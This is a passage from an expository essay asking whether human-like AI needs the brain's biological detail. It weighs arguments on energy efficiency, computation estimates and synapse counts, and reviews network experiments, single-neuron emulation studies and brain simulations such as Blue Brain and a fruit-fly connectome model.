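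Hanson infers that anyone who expects ordinary AI to arrive first must believe both that human-level intelligence has a solution far simpler than the brain and that brain cells cannot be simplified much. He doubts the first because evolution would have had to miss the simple solution despite a long search for variations on the brain that use fewer resources. He also thinks that people mostly use "intelligence" to mean "mental betterness", and he sees no reason why a long list of ways to be better should have a simple common source. Even if a simple program could do each task, doing them all might take a complex one. He doubts that brain cells are so hard to simplify because their contribution looks fairly simple in the parts of the brain that researchers have emulated, such as the first stages of sight and hearing.

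Part of this case is out of date. Hanson wrote that successful artificial systems had done only a small range of human tasks, but a single language model now does a very wide range. He also assumed that engineers must understand something well enough to replace it, but training can produce a substitute that nobody fully understands. His doubt about the remaining abilities is still reasonable, because the abilities that scaling has not produced may be the ones that depend on the most complexity. But he compared only the difficulty of the two routes. Even if he is right that cells are easier to model than brains, a machine without any model of cells could still reach human-like intelligence.

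### Whether efficient machines would resemble brains

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, disputes the claim that machines escape the brain's limits. He argues that brains are already close to the limits physics sets for any conventional computer, so efficient machines would come to resemble them. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

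Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reliable signalling takes more, and Cannell puts the cost of sending one bit along a wire at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules for every nanometre. He estimates that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, which carries 10 bits a second on average. The power $P$ needed for signalling is then

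$$P = 10^{18} \times 10 \times 10^{-19} = 1 \text{ watt}$$

By a separate calculation, the synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain's 20 watts would then be roughly 10 to 20 times the minimum.

Cannell thinks the brain's slowness is efficient too, because it lets the brain use all of an enormous memory with little energy. By his estimate, a graphics chip from 2021 could perform about as many operations a second as a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding a brain-sized network would take about 1,000 such chips. He expects designers who want to save energy to put memory and processing in the same place, as brains do.

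The estimate of the energy that wires use is a weak point in the calculation. A standard copper network cable can carry 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres. At Cannell's figure of 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, that would take 100 watts for each direction, but the equipment at each end uses only 2 to 5 watts. The figure may be fair for the tiny wires inside a chip, but it is not a minimum for wires in general.

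Even if brains are as efficient as Cannell thinks, several quite different designs could be equally efficient. A machine also needs to save energy only if its owner is short of it. Cannell estimates that an artificial network the size of a brain might use 1 kilowatt, about 100 times his figure for a brain. He adds that this would hardly matter, since human labour costs at least 10,000 times as much as the energy a worker uses. Much of the resemblance he predicts is also in the hardware. A chip that stored parameters where it used them could run an ordinary language model, sharing part of the brain's implementation but not its algorithm.

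### Limits as a source of intelligence

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths raised a different objection in 2020. He argued that limits on time, computation and communication give human intelligence its character. People have short lives, so they have to learn quickly. Each person has only one brain, so people break large problems into parts. They cannot copy knowledge directly between brains, so they rely on language and teaching, and each generation builds on what the last one passed down. If Griffiths is right, coping with these limits is a large part of human intelligence.

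A machine without these limits would be under less pressure to develop the same abilities on its own. However, an ability can sometimes be acquired without the conditions that produced it in people. Language models learn from text that people wrote under all three limits, and it is full of problems broken into parts and explanations meant for other people. A model could pick up those habits from that text. Rapid learning is probably harder to acquire this way, because a text records what its author learned but not the changes in the author's brain that made the learning fast.

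Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, include economy in their definition of intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". They distinguish intelligence from capability, which is success at particular tasks. A calculator is more capable than any person at arithmetic, but it cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. A gifted mathematician may calculate badly and still explain a great deal with a few ideas. The inverse-square law, for instance, applies to gravity, electric charge and sound, so someone who understands it in one field can use it in another. Krakauer and colleagues think language models have so far shown capability at best.

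Krakauer and colleagues give an example from research on monkeys and people who learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both species developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that let them infer which set applied. People could also form the pattern within minutes when someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model. Language models change their behaviour when they receive instructions, but that alone does not show whether their internal activity reorganises in a comparable way.

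How much this counts against scaling depends partly on what "human-like" means. If it means matching what people do, a machine that does so by brute force qualifies. But the difference between brute force and compact solutions can be tested, because compact solutions should carry over to unfamiliar problems better than a large collection of special cases. A network may not need to be short of energy to find compact solutions. Researchers trained one only on legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. Even this small example is disputed, because another study described what the network had learned as a "bag of heuristics".

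Bakshi goes further and lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, including symbols connected to things in the world, reasoning about causes, a body, and participation in a culture and its institutions. Each must be necessary for any general intelligence, not just typical of people, and have support from at least two independent fields. Bakshi argues that progress on one requirement does not bring progress on the others, so scaling alone cannot be enough. The discussion of the body also covers how a limited supply of calories held back brain size and how the energy needed for thinking shaped attention and memory. Bakshi leaves open whether a machine that never faced such scarcity lacks something essential or is just a different kind of intelligence.

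The list works better as a set of questions than as a proof. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, examined six of the requirements in depth and describes the other 17 as candidates. Bakshi also accepts that people are the only available example of general intelligence, which makes it very hard to show that any property is necessary for every possible kind. Someone who had only ever seen birds fly might have listed feathers as a requirement for flight. Bakshi does make falsifiable predictions. One is that, within one generation of models, no single new design will bring proportional gains on both tasks that depend on a body and tasks that do not.

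### Why enough computation does not imply the right algorithm

Leaving out the brain's detail would help little if computers were far too weak to do the brain's work. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how much power would be enough. He measured it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

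Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and used the brain's energy budget to set an upper bound. He found estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

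The figure of 10¹⁵ is easy to reconstruct roughly. If a brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each handles a signal every two seconds, and each signal takes 10 operations to model, the total is

$$2 \times 10^{14} \times 0.5 \times 10 = 10^{15} \text{ FLOP a second}$$

With Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second, it would be about 3 × 10¹⁴. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain working at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison depends heavily on the rate assumed for the brain:

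| Assumed rate for a brain (FLOP a second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training as a multiple of that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

Training Grok 4 took more computation than a brain performs in 30 years, even at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation. If computation were all that mattered, Grok 4 should have been able to do anything a 30-year-old can. But language models are still weak at learning on the job and retaining what they learn.

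Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which he warned "may be very hard to create". He noted that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower figures. The comparison with a lifetime is also loose because a newborn's brain already benefits from evolution, which acted as a form of prior training.

Finding the shortest route shows how much the algorithm can matter. Suppose a courier wants the shortest round trip through 30 towns. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, so a computer that checked 10¹⁵ of them a second would need about 140 million years, and no realistic increase in computing power would make this method practical. A method published in 1962 finds the best routes through small groups of towns and uses them to build longer ones. It takes about 10¹² steps, which the same computer could complete in a thousandth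 of a second.

Training is one way to find a good algorithm. As Carlsmith points out, it uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Training a network takes far more computation than running it once trained. One image-recognition network needed about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and only 10¹⁰ to classify a picture. But training can find only algorithms that the network's design allows and that the training data and rewards favour.

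### Counting synapses

Another comparison seems to show that today's models are much too small. Wright and colleagues, who propose building trained networks directly into materials such as patterned glass, call it the "biology counting argument". The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, while the largest language models have about 10¹² parameters, a hundred times fewer. Real neurons also behave in more complex ways than artificial units, so matching one synapse might take many parameters. On this reasoning, human-level intelligence might take 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. At 8 bits each, 10¹⁸ parameters would take about 90 days to read once over a connection carrying a trillion bits a second. Wright and colleagues do not claim to know whether AI will need models that large.

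The argument treats synapses and parameters as comparable units, but machines can reuse parameters in ways that brains cannot reuse synapses. The visual cortex needs separate circuits to detect edges in each part of the visual field. An artificial vision network can apply one small set of parameters to every part of an image, and a language model uses the same parameters for every token it reads. A machine therefore needs fewer parameters for such tasks than a brain needs synapses, though nobody knows how many fewer.

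Comparisons between animals also suggest that neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence. An elephant's brain has about 250 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a human brain. A long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion in its neocortex, nearly twice the human figure. How a brain arranges and uses its neurons must matter a great deal.

Even if the counting argument were right, it would be a reason to build larger models. A shortage of parameters is not evidence that a network needs spikes, ion channels or different types of cells.

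## Experiments that test which biological details matter

Researchers can test whether a biological detail matters by training two artificial networks that differ only in that detail and comparing them. Living brains are harder to experiment on, since nobody can, for example, give one unlimited energy and see whether it still becomes intelligent. Researchers can also start from a detailed model of a neuron and look for the simplest artificial substitute.

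### Networks with positions and wiring costs

In 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained a recurrent artificial network under a wiring constraint similar to the brain's. According to the University of Cambridge, they assigned each unit a position in a virtual space and made distant units harder to connect. The network had to learn a simplified version of a maze task given to rats and macaques. To choose the shortest route, it had to remember the goal and combine that with information about the available routes.

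Training lowered the sum of the network's errors and its wiring cost:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{task error} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $c_{ij}$ measures how easily signals can pass between them through the whole network. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the wiring penalty. Other things being equal, a connection four times as long incurs four times the penalty.

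The trained networks had several features of real brains. Some units became hubs with many connections. Units formed tightly linked groups with short paths between them, and units with similar functions ended up close together. Single units also responded to more than one kind of information, such as the goal at one moment and the next step at another.

The wiring penalty mainly changed the networks' internal layout and did not make them better at the maze. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, credit the design with "preserving strong task performance". Sheeran (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, found the same kind of grouping whether the networks' units sent graded signals or spikes, so spikes seem to make little difference, at least for this feature.

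### Whether resembling a brain improves performance

In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well networks performed separately from how closely they resembled the brain. They trained 100 networks of each of three types. Each network had 100 units standing for regions of the brain's left hemisphere. The plain type had no spatial constraints. In the second type, information could enter only through units in the visual cortex and leave only through units in the association cortex, which combines information from several senses. The third type had the same restriction and a wiring penalty based on real distances between brain regions.

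Each network saw a target pattern, then three test patterns with delays between them, and had to respond only to the one that matched. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Beyh and colleagues also used the networks' activity to predict brain scans of 100 adults doing a different memory task. They measured how far the predictions beat random ones, in standard deviations:

| Type of network | Final accuracy | Training rounds until performance levelled off | Prediction of brain scans |
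|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92% | 4,019 | About 0 |
| Restricted input and output | 74% | 21,150 | About 0 |
| Restricted, with brain distances | 76% | 11,729 | 5.5 |

In this experiment, the plain networks resembled the brain least and predicted brain activity no better than chance, yet they learned fastest and scored highest. Brain distances sped up learning only in networks that the restriction on input and output had slowed down.

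Beyh and colleagues trained 200 more networks on false maps that no longer matched the real cortex but still gave neighbouring regions similar distances to everything else. Those networks scored 3.4 on the same scale, so more than half of the apparent resemblance came from the smoothness of the layout, though the real map also contributed.

Shakiba and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about biological detail. They used recordings and microscope images of the visual cortex of one mouse. Some of their networks took the positions of their units from real neurons, and some took their starting weights from how closely pairs of neurons had fired together while the mouse watched videos. They trained 11 variants, each with 312 units, on three tasks. One was a choice much like the maze task, another was to judge the main direction of a noisy stimulus, and the third was to respond to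 one signal but not another. A selection of the results shows the pattern:

| Variant | Maze-like choice | Noisy direction | Respond or hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 63% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Artificial grid, with wiring cost | 62% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Real positions, with wiring cost | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| Real positions and activity-based weights, with wiring cost | 92% | 87% | 95% |
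| The same, but with the weights shuffled | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Accuracy rose a great deal, especially with the activity-based starting weights. But shuffling those weights among the connections did not reduce accuracy, so their benefit did not depend on which mouse neurons had been active together. It seems to have come from the overall distribution of starting values, which an engineer could choose without mouse data.

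In another control, Shakiba and colleagues kept the original pattern of connections but drew new strengths from the same overall distribution, and performance fell. They conclude that the exact strengths carry useful information. But shuffling should also have destroyed much of that information, so the two controls are hard to reconcile.

The plain networks were also a weak baseline. After 10 rounds of training, they still performed at chance on two of the three tasks. Beyh and colleagues' plain networks, which trained for thousands of rounds, did very well on a memory task that looks at least as hard. A round may not involve the same amount of data in both experiments, but the difference in performance suggests that the mouse data gave the networks a better start rather than an ability that plain networks could not acquire. The variant with an artificial grid, which is the closest to Achterberg's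 design, did no better than the plain network.

Akarca argues in *AI needs the constraints of the human brain* that brains evolved under a trade-off between the benefits and drawbacks of using energy, and that modern AI models barely reflect this trade-off. Achterberg expects robots' brains to look more like ours, because robots also have to process changing information with limited power. This argument is good for battery-powered robots but weaker for language models in data centres.

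### What an energy cost does to single neurons

A biological detail could also affect which algorithm a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, separate details that constrain which algorithm the brain uses from details that only help it run that algorithm. They compare this with a computer, where a shortage of memory limits which programs can run. The way a manufacturer treats the silicon in a chip is vital to making the chip work, but it doesn't determine which programs the chip can run.

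They expect only a few details to constrain the algorithm. Two of their main candidates are that firing rates cannot be negative and that firing and strong connections use energy. Together, these can lead each neuron to represent a single variable.

A case with two neurons shows why. Suppose the neurons have to represent the brightness of a light, $x$, and the loudness of a sound, $y$, which vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. One option is to give each neuron its own variable:

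$$n_1 = 1 + x, \qquad n_2 = 1 + y$$

The neurons need a baseline of 1 because $x$ and $y$ can fall to −1 and a firing rate cannot go below zero. Each neuron's average rate is then 1. The other option is for both neurons to represent mixtures:

$$n_1 = \sqrt{2} + \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \sqrt{2} + \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ makes the rates vary as much as before, so the comparison is fair. But when the light is at its dimmest and the sound at its quietest, the mixture in the first neuron falls to −1.41, so that neuron needs a baseline of 1.41. The second neuron needs the same baseline. This raises the average rate by 41%, although the neurons carry the same information. If firing rates could be negative, neither option would need a baseline, and this reason for separating the variables would disappear.

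The result also depends on which values occur together in the world the neurons represent. Suppose brightness and loudness were never extreme at the same time, so that their sizes never added up to more than 1. The mixed neurons would need a baseline of only 0.71, while the separate ones would still need 1, so mixing would take less activity. Whittington and Dorrell cite work showing that neurons separate variables only when the variables occur in a wide enough range of combinations. They use this to explain why some neurons that map an animal's surroundings change their firing patterns near rewards.

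Achterberg's networks also had a penalty that represented limited resources, but their units coded mixtures of the goal and the best next step in a maze. The results need not conflict, because the penalty was on wiring rather than firing, and the goal and the best next step are related. But knowing that a network has limited resources is not enough to predict what its units will code.

### When the cost decides the algorithm

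Whittington and Dorrell's stronger example comes from a puzzle that Jarvis and colleagues devised in 2025, based on a classic problem called XOR ("exclusive or"). In XOR, a network receives two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and has to answer 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do this. The "twisted" version adds a third number that reveals the answer, because it is $\Delta$ when the first two match and $-\Delta$ when they differ.

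The network has one layer of units between its input and output, and each unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. It can solve the puzzle in two ways. It can ignore the first two numbers and read the third, which takes two units, one for positive values and one for negative. Or it can use four units, one for each possible combination of inputs.

Whittington and Dorrell take the sum of all the squared weights as the energy cost. In the two-unit solution, each unit has an incoming weight of size $\alpha$ and an outgoing weight of size $\beta$. The output has the right size only if $\alpha\beta\Delta = 1$, and the cheapest way to achieve that is to make both weights equal to $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$. The same reasoning gives the cost of the four-unit solution, where each unit's incoming weights point towards one of the four inputs, at a distance of $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$ from zero:

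$$C_{\text{two}} = 2(\alpha^2 + \beta^2) = \frac{4}{\Delta}, \qquad C_{\text{four}} = \frac{8}{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}$$

The costs are equal when $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82:

| Size of the clue, $\Delta$ | Cost with two units | Cost with four units | Cheaper algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 5.3 | Recognise each combination |
| 0.82 | 4.9 | 4.9 | Neither |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | Read the clue |

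A weak clue needs large weights to amplify it, so when the clue's strength is below 0.82, solving the puzzle without the clue takes smaller weights. Recordings from single units would show which algorithm the network had learned, because each unit would respond either to the clue or to one particular combination.

The example proves that a penalty on connections can select an algorithm, but it does not prove that brains need such a penalty. Jarvis and colleagues had already found the same switching point without one, by calculating which solution the network learns faster. The penalty is also not specific to biology, since engineers routinely penalise large weights when training networks, including language models, to stop them from fitting their data too closely.

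### Details that may matter little

Whittington and Dorrell list details that they expect to have little influence on the brain's algorithms in most cases known so far. The list includes ion channels, spikes, dendrites, the rules by which synapses change, the brain's supporting cells, signalling and gene activity inside cells, the balance between excitation and inhibition, and rhythmic activity. They suspect that neurotransmitters, neuromodulators, the layers of the cortex and its small local circuits affect how the brain carries out an algorithm but not which one it uses.

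Part of their evidence is that simple networks of point neurons have explained how flies keep track of their heading and how dopamine neurons signal unexpected rewards. More recently, *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained only to recognise speech could predict spikes in the hearing areas of squirrel monkeys. For some recording sites, the networks accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could explain. They predicted spike counts in windows as short as 20 milliseconds, so the results don't show that finer timing is unimportant.

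A network's architecture seems to matter more than these details. Whittington and Dorrell describe tasks in which networks had to remember sequences. Ordinary recurrent networks learned to keep each item in its own slot, as the prefrontal cortex appears to do. Networks with a separate memory store learned to track their position in the sequence instead, more like the hippocampus. Architecture can therefore change which algorithm a network learns for the same task, even if the units are equally simple.

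Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Testing it requires knowing what a brain region computes and which algorithm it uses, and in vision researchers often don't know what the task is. They also give exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of their spikes, and dopamine signals that mark memories for later replay. For scaled-up language models, the most important restriction is that the argument covers how a brain's networks operate, not how its synapses learn, so a detail that has little effect on a trained network could still matter for lifelong learning.

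### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) studied the question at the level of a single cell, using a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex, a large cell with long branching dendrites. They fed the model a wide variety of synaptic inputs and recorded its output millisecond by millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks to predict that output from the same inputs and looked for the smallest network that could do it accurately.

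As a check, they tried the method on a point neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The pyramidal neuron needed a network with five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where the team worked, gives the size of the pyramidal neuron's substitute as around 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at synapses that respond strongly only if a neurotransmitter arrives while that part of the cell is already excited. Inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can therefore strengthen one another. When the team removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was sufficient, according to ELSC (2021).

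The number of layers also depends on how accurate the imitation has to be. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, which reused the method, notes that performance was already close to its maximum with four layers. In an older study described in *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers to predict the output of a pyramidal neuron. Studies of that period tried to match a neuron's average firing rate, which is much easier than matching each spike.

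Taken at face value, these substitutes would make a brain emulation very expensive. The seven-layer version has 9.2 million parameters. If it uses each of them for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, it performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second. For all 19 billion neurons in the neocortex, that comes to

$$1.8 \times 10^{10} \times 1.9 \times 10^{10} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP a second}$$

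This is about 350,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would more likely than not be enough to match a whole brain. But not every neuron would need 9.2 million new parameters, because neurons of the same type could share most of them.

The calculation estimates the resources needed to imitate neurons in this way, but intelligence may not need everything a neuron can do. An artificial network that predicted every small change of voltage in a transistor would also be large, yet a computer chip uses the transistor mainly as a switch. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a model's responses to a very wide range of inputs, and a living brain may use only some of those responses. ELSC leaves it to future work to find out which of a neuron's abilities the brain uses.

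Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, argues that such details have "substantial system-wide ramifications", because a neuron that recognises patterns in time changes what a whole circuit can do. In one of his models, each incoming axon makes several contacts at different places on the dendrites. Signals from the more distant contacts arrive later and more spread out, so the cell receives several delayed copies of each spike. With a simple learning rule, it can learn to fire at precise moments in response to particular sequences.

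The dendrites of a single neuron can solve XOR. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes calcium signals in dendrites that are strongest when the input is just enough to trigger them and weaken as the input grows. One active input can therefore produce a large response, and two together a small one. A few point neurons can solve the same problem, so dendrites reduce the number of cells needed but don't make a new kind of computation possible.

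An artificial network can also reproduce a molecule's effect without containing the molecule. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, a network learned to reproduce a detailed neuron model's response to NMDA receptors. Two inputs that were each too weak to make the cell fire could together make it fire if they arrived close in time. If this sensitivity to timing proves useful for intelligence, engineers can train a network to have it or build it in.

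### A detail that adds an ability

Brains also contain time cells, neurons that fire at particular delays after an event. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* discusses artificial networks that have similar units and can recognise a pattern even when it arrives faster or slower than in training. Borrowing this feature from the brain changes what a network can do as well as how it is organised.

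The ability comes from how the delays are spaced. Suppose the units respond to what happened 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds ago, so that each delay is twice the one before. Two sounds that occurred 1 and 2 seconds ago activate the first and second units. If the recording plays at half speed, the sounds occurred 2 and 4 seconds ago and activate the second and third. The pattern has moved along by one place but kept its shape, because multiplying a time by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm:

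$$\log(ct) = \log c + \log t$$

The next layer searches for the same shape at every position, so it recognises the pattern at either speed. An ordinary network might have to learn each speed from examples. The useful part is the spacing, a mathematical rule that software can follow without imitating the cells.

### From small networks to large ones

These experiments used tiny networks. Shakiba's had 312 units and at most about 97,000 connections among them, while the largest language models have about ten million times as many parameters. Most of the tasks had only two to four possible answers, and none involved language, long chains of reasoning or months of learning.

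Results at this scale could make a biological detail look more or less important than it is. A detail that helps a small network learn quickly might make no difference to a large one with plenty of training, and one that does nothing for a maze task might matter when a network has to learn many things in succession without forgetting the earlier ones.

Most of the experiments also measured how closely a network's layout or the behaviour of its units resembled a brain's, and Beyh and colleagues' plain networks performed best without that resemblance. A more direct test would be to build networks from detailed neurons, train them on a task, and remove one feature at a time to see when performance suffers. Beniaguev describes a series of such experiments at the end of his thesis, but in 2023 they were still mostly a plan.

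## What detailed simulations of brains have achieved

The main alternative to scaling up a simple network is brain emulation, in which researchers copy a real brain in as much detail as they can. They record the activity of neurons, map the wiring between them, and then build a computer model from both kinds of data.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

A functional MRI scanner covers the whole human brain, but each measurement averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. To follow single neurons, researchers have to implant electrodes, or genetically modify an animal so that its neurons light up when they fire, then film them through a microscope. In mammals, these methods cover a few cubic millimetres at most. Schons and his co-authors found no published recording of every neuron in any animal's brain.

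The second step produces a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. The finest nerve fibres are tens of nanometres wide, so researchers usually cut the brain into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct the places where it has split a neuron in two or merged two neurons into one. This proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take more than 40 hours for a complex mouse neuron. An axon one centimetre long crosses about 670,000 slices if each is 15 nanometres thick, so even software that makes one error per 100,000 slices would make about seven along its length.

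A connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a connectome leaves out a great deal that a model needs, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers take these values from earlier experiments, adjust them until the model's activity matches recordings, or guess.

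Schons's figures show how uneven the data are:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest share recorded at once | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | 50% | Complete since 1986 |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | 80% | In progress |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 1% | Complete since 2024 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 2% | Samples of about 1 cubic millimetre |
| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% | No whole-brain map |

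### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, the best-known attempt at a detailed model, began in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent's brain. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, later said in a TED talk that he could simulate an entire human brain on supercomputers within 10 years. *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, an opinion piece in Scientific American by a director who filmed the project for a decade, reports that after about three years of filming, the project could show striking animations of a small piece of simulated rat brain but had made little progress towards a human one.

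The European Union then backed a larger successor, the Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade. About a year after it won the money, more than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its plan for simulating a brain and to Markram's leadership. The two projects produced useful tools and data, but neither came close to a working simulation of a human brain. Blue Brain also published models of parts of the rat brain, with up to 4.2 million neurons, less than a tenth of the number in a whole rat brain.

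Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, asked Blue Brain's director how anyone would know if the simulated activity was wrong. The project's researchers had no complete wiring diagram, so they had to make assumptions about which neurons connect. They also could not judge the simulation by its behaviour, because it was a piece of cortex with no body to control and no problem to solve.

The director also doubts that a predictable computer program could capture the random errors of living cells. This objection is weaker, because a program can add random numbers wherever neurons are unpredictable. It is harder to know how much randomness to add, which again depends on good recordings.

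The history of detailed brain simulations is a poor test of whether intelligence needs biological detail, because nobody could tell whether the many details in Blue Brain's models were the right ones.

### A fly brain made of simple neurons

A later model of the fruit fly had an answer to Seung's question, because its makers could check its predictions in living flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the wiring of 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult fly. They used a prediction of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. All the model's neurons are identical point neurons that follow two equations:

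$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back to a resting level $V_{\text{rest}}$ of −52 millivolts when no input arrives. The input $g$ fades within a few milliseconds ($\tau$ is 5 milliseconds), and $T$ (20 milliseconds) sets how quickly the voltage responds. When one neuron fires, the input to the next jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them, upwards if excitatory and downwards if inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Solving the equations shows that a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, so a neuron usually needs several inputs close together in time.

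The figure of 0.275 was the only one the team adjusted. The rest came from the connectome and earlier experiments.

To imitate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, the motor neuron fired strongly in all the simulations. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired strongly in only 1 of 100 simulations.

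The researchers also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 did cause extension. So 95% of these predictions were correct, but a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

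Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to slightly salty food. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, though they could not block the response to very strong sugar the way a bitter taste can. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. These counts alone were not enough to predict how the cell would respond to each group, but the model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this.

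The model leaves out the shape of neurons, differences between their receptors, direct electrical connections, neurons that signal without spikes, internal states such as hunger, and long-range chemical signals. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, and its connections never change.

Some of these omissions probably explain its mistakes. Inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect, so the model did badly with neuron types that work by inhibiting others. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which real flies need to start feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small proteins that can act as neuromodulators. They reduced the activity of a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, but only in Usnea cells, and this had the same effect as silencing those cells.

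The fly model is good evidence that simulated neurons without branching dendrites or varied ion channels can reproduce part of what a brain does, at least for quick reactions to taste and touch. The Usnea result is evidence that neuromodulators matter even for these reactions, although a simulation might need only their effect, not their chemistry.

The fly model used simple neurons but extremely detailed wiring, and the shuffling test showed that it depended on that wiring. A language model has to get its parameters from training. The fly model was not trained in this way, so it can't show whether simple neurons can learn as brains do. Flies may also be unusually easy to model from their wiring. Mineault points out that the wiring is much the same from fly to fly and largely determines what each circuit does, whereas much of the mammalian cortex depends on learning.

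### Why the worm is still difficult

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet Schons describes the behaviour of the best digital worms as limited and often inaccurate. The OpenWorm project, which began in the 2010s, combined the wiring with models of ion channels and the worm's body. A newer model, BAAIWorm, links a simulated nervous system to a body that moves towards simulated chemicals.

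The worm's nervous system is small but not simple. Most of its neurons do not fire spikes, so a modeller cannot treat them like the neurons in the fly model. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the wiring alone was a poor guide to how activity spread, because some signals travel outside the synapses. Even the best recordings include only about half the worm's neurons.

OpenWorm has also been a small project. It lists about 125 contributors after a decade, and it relied on data that other laboratories had collected for their own purposes. A larger project might have got further.

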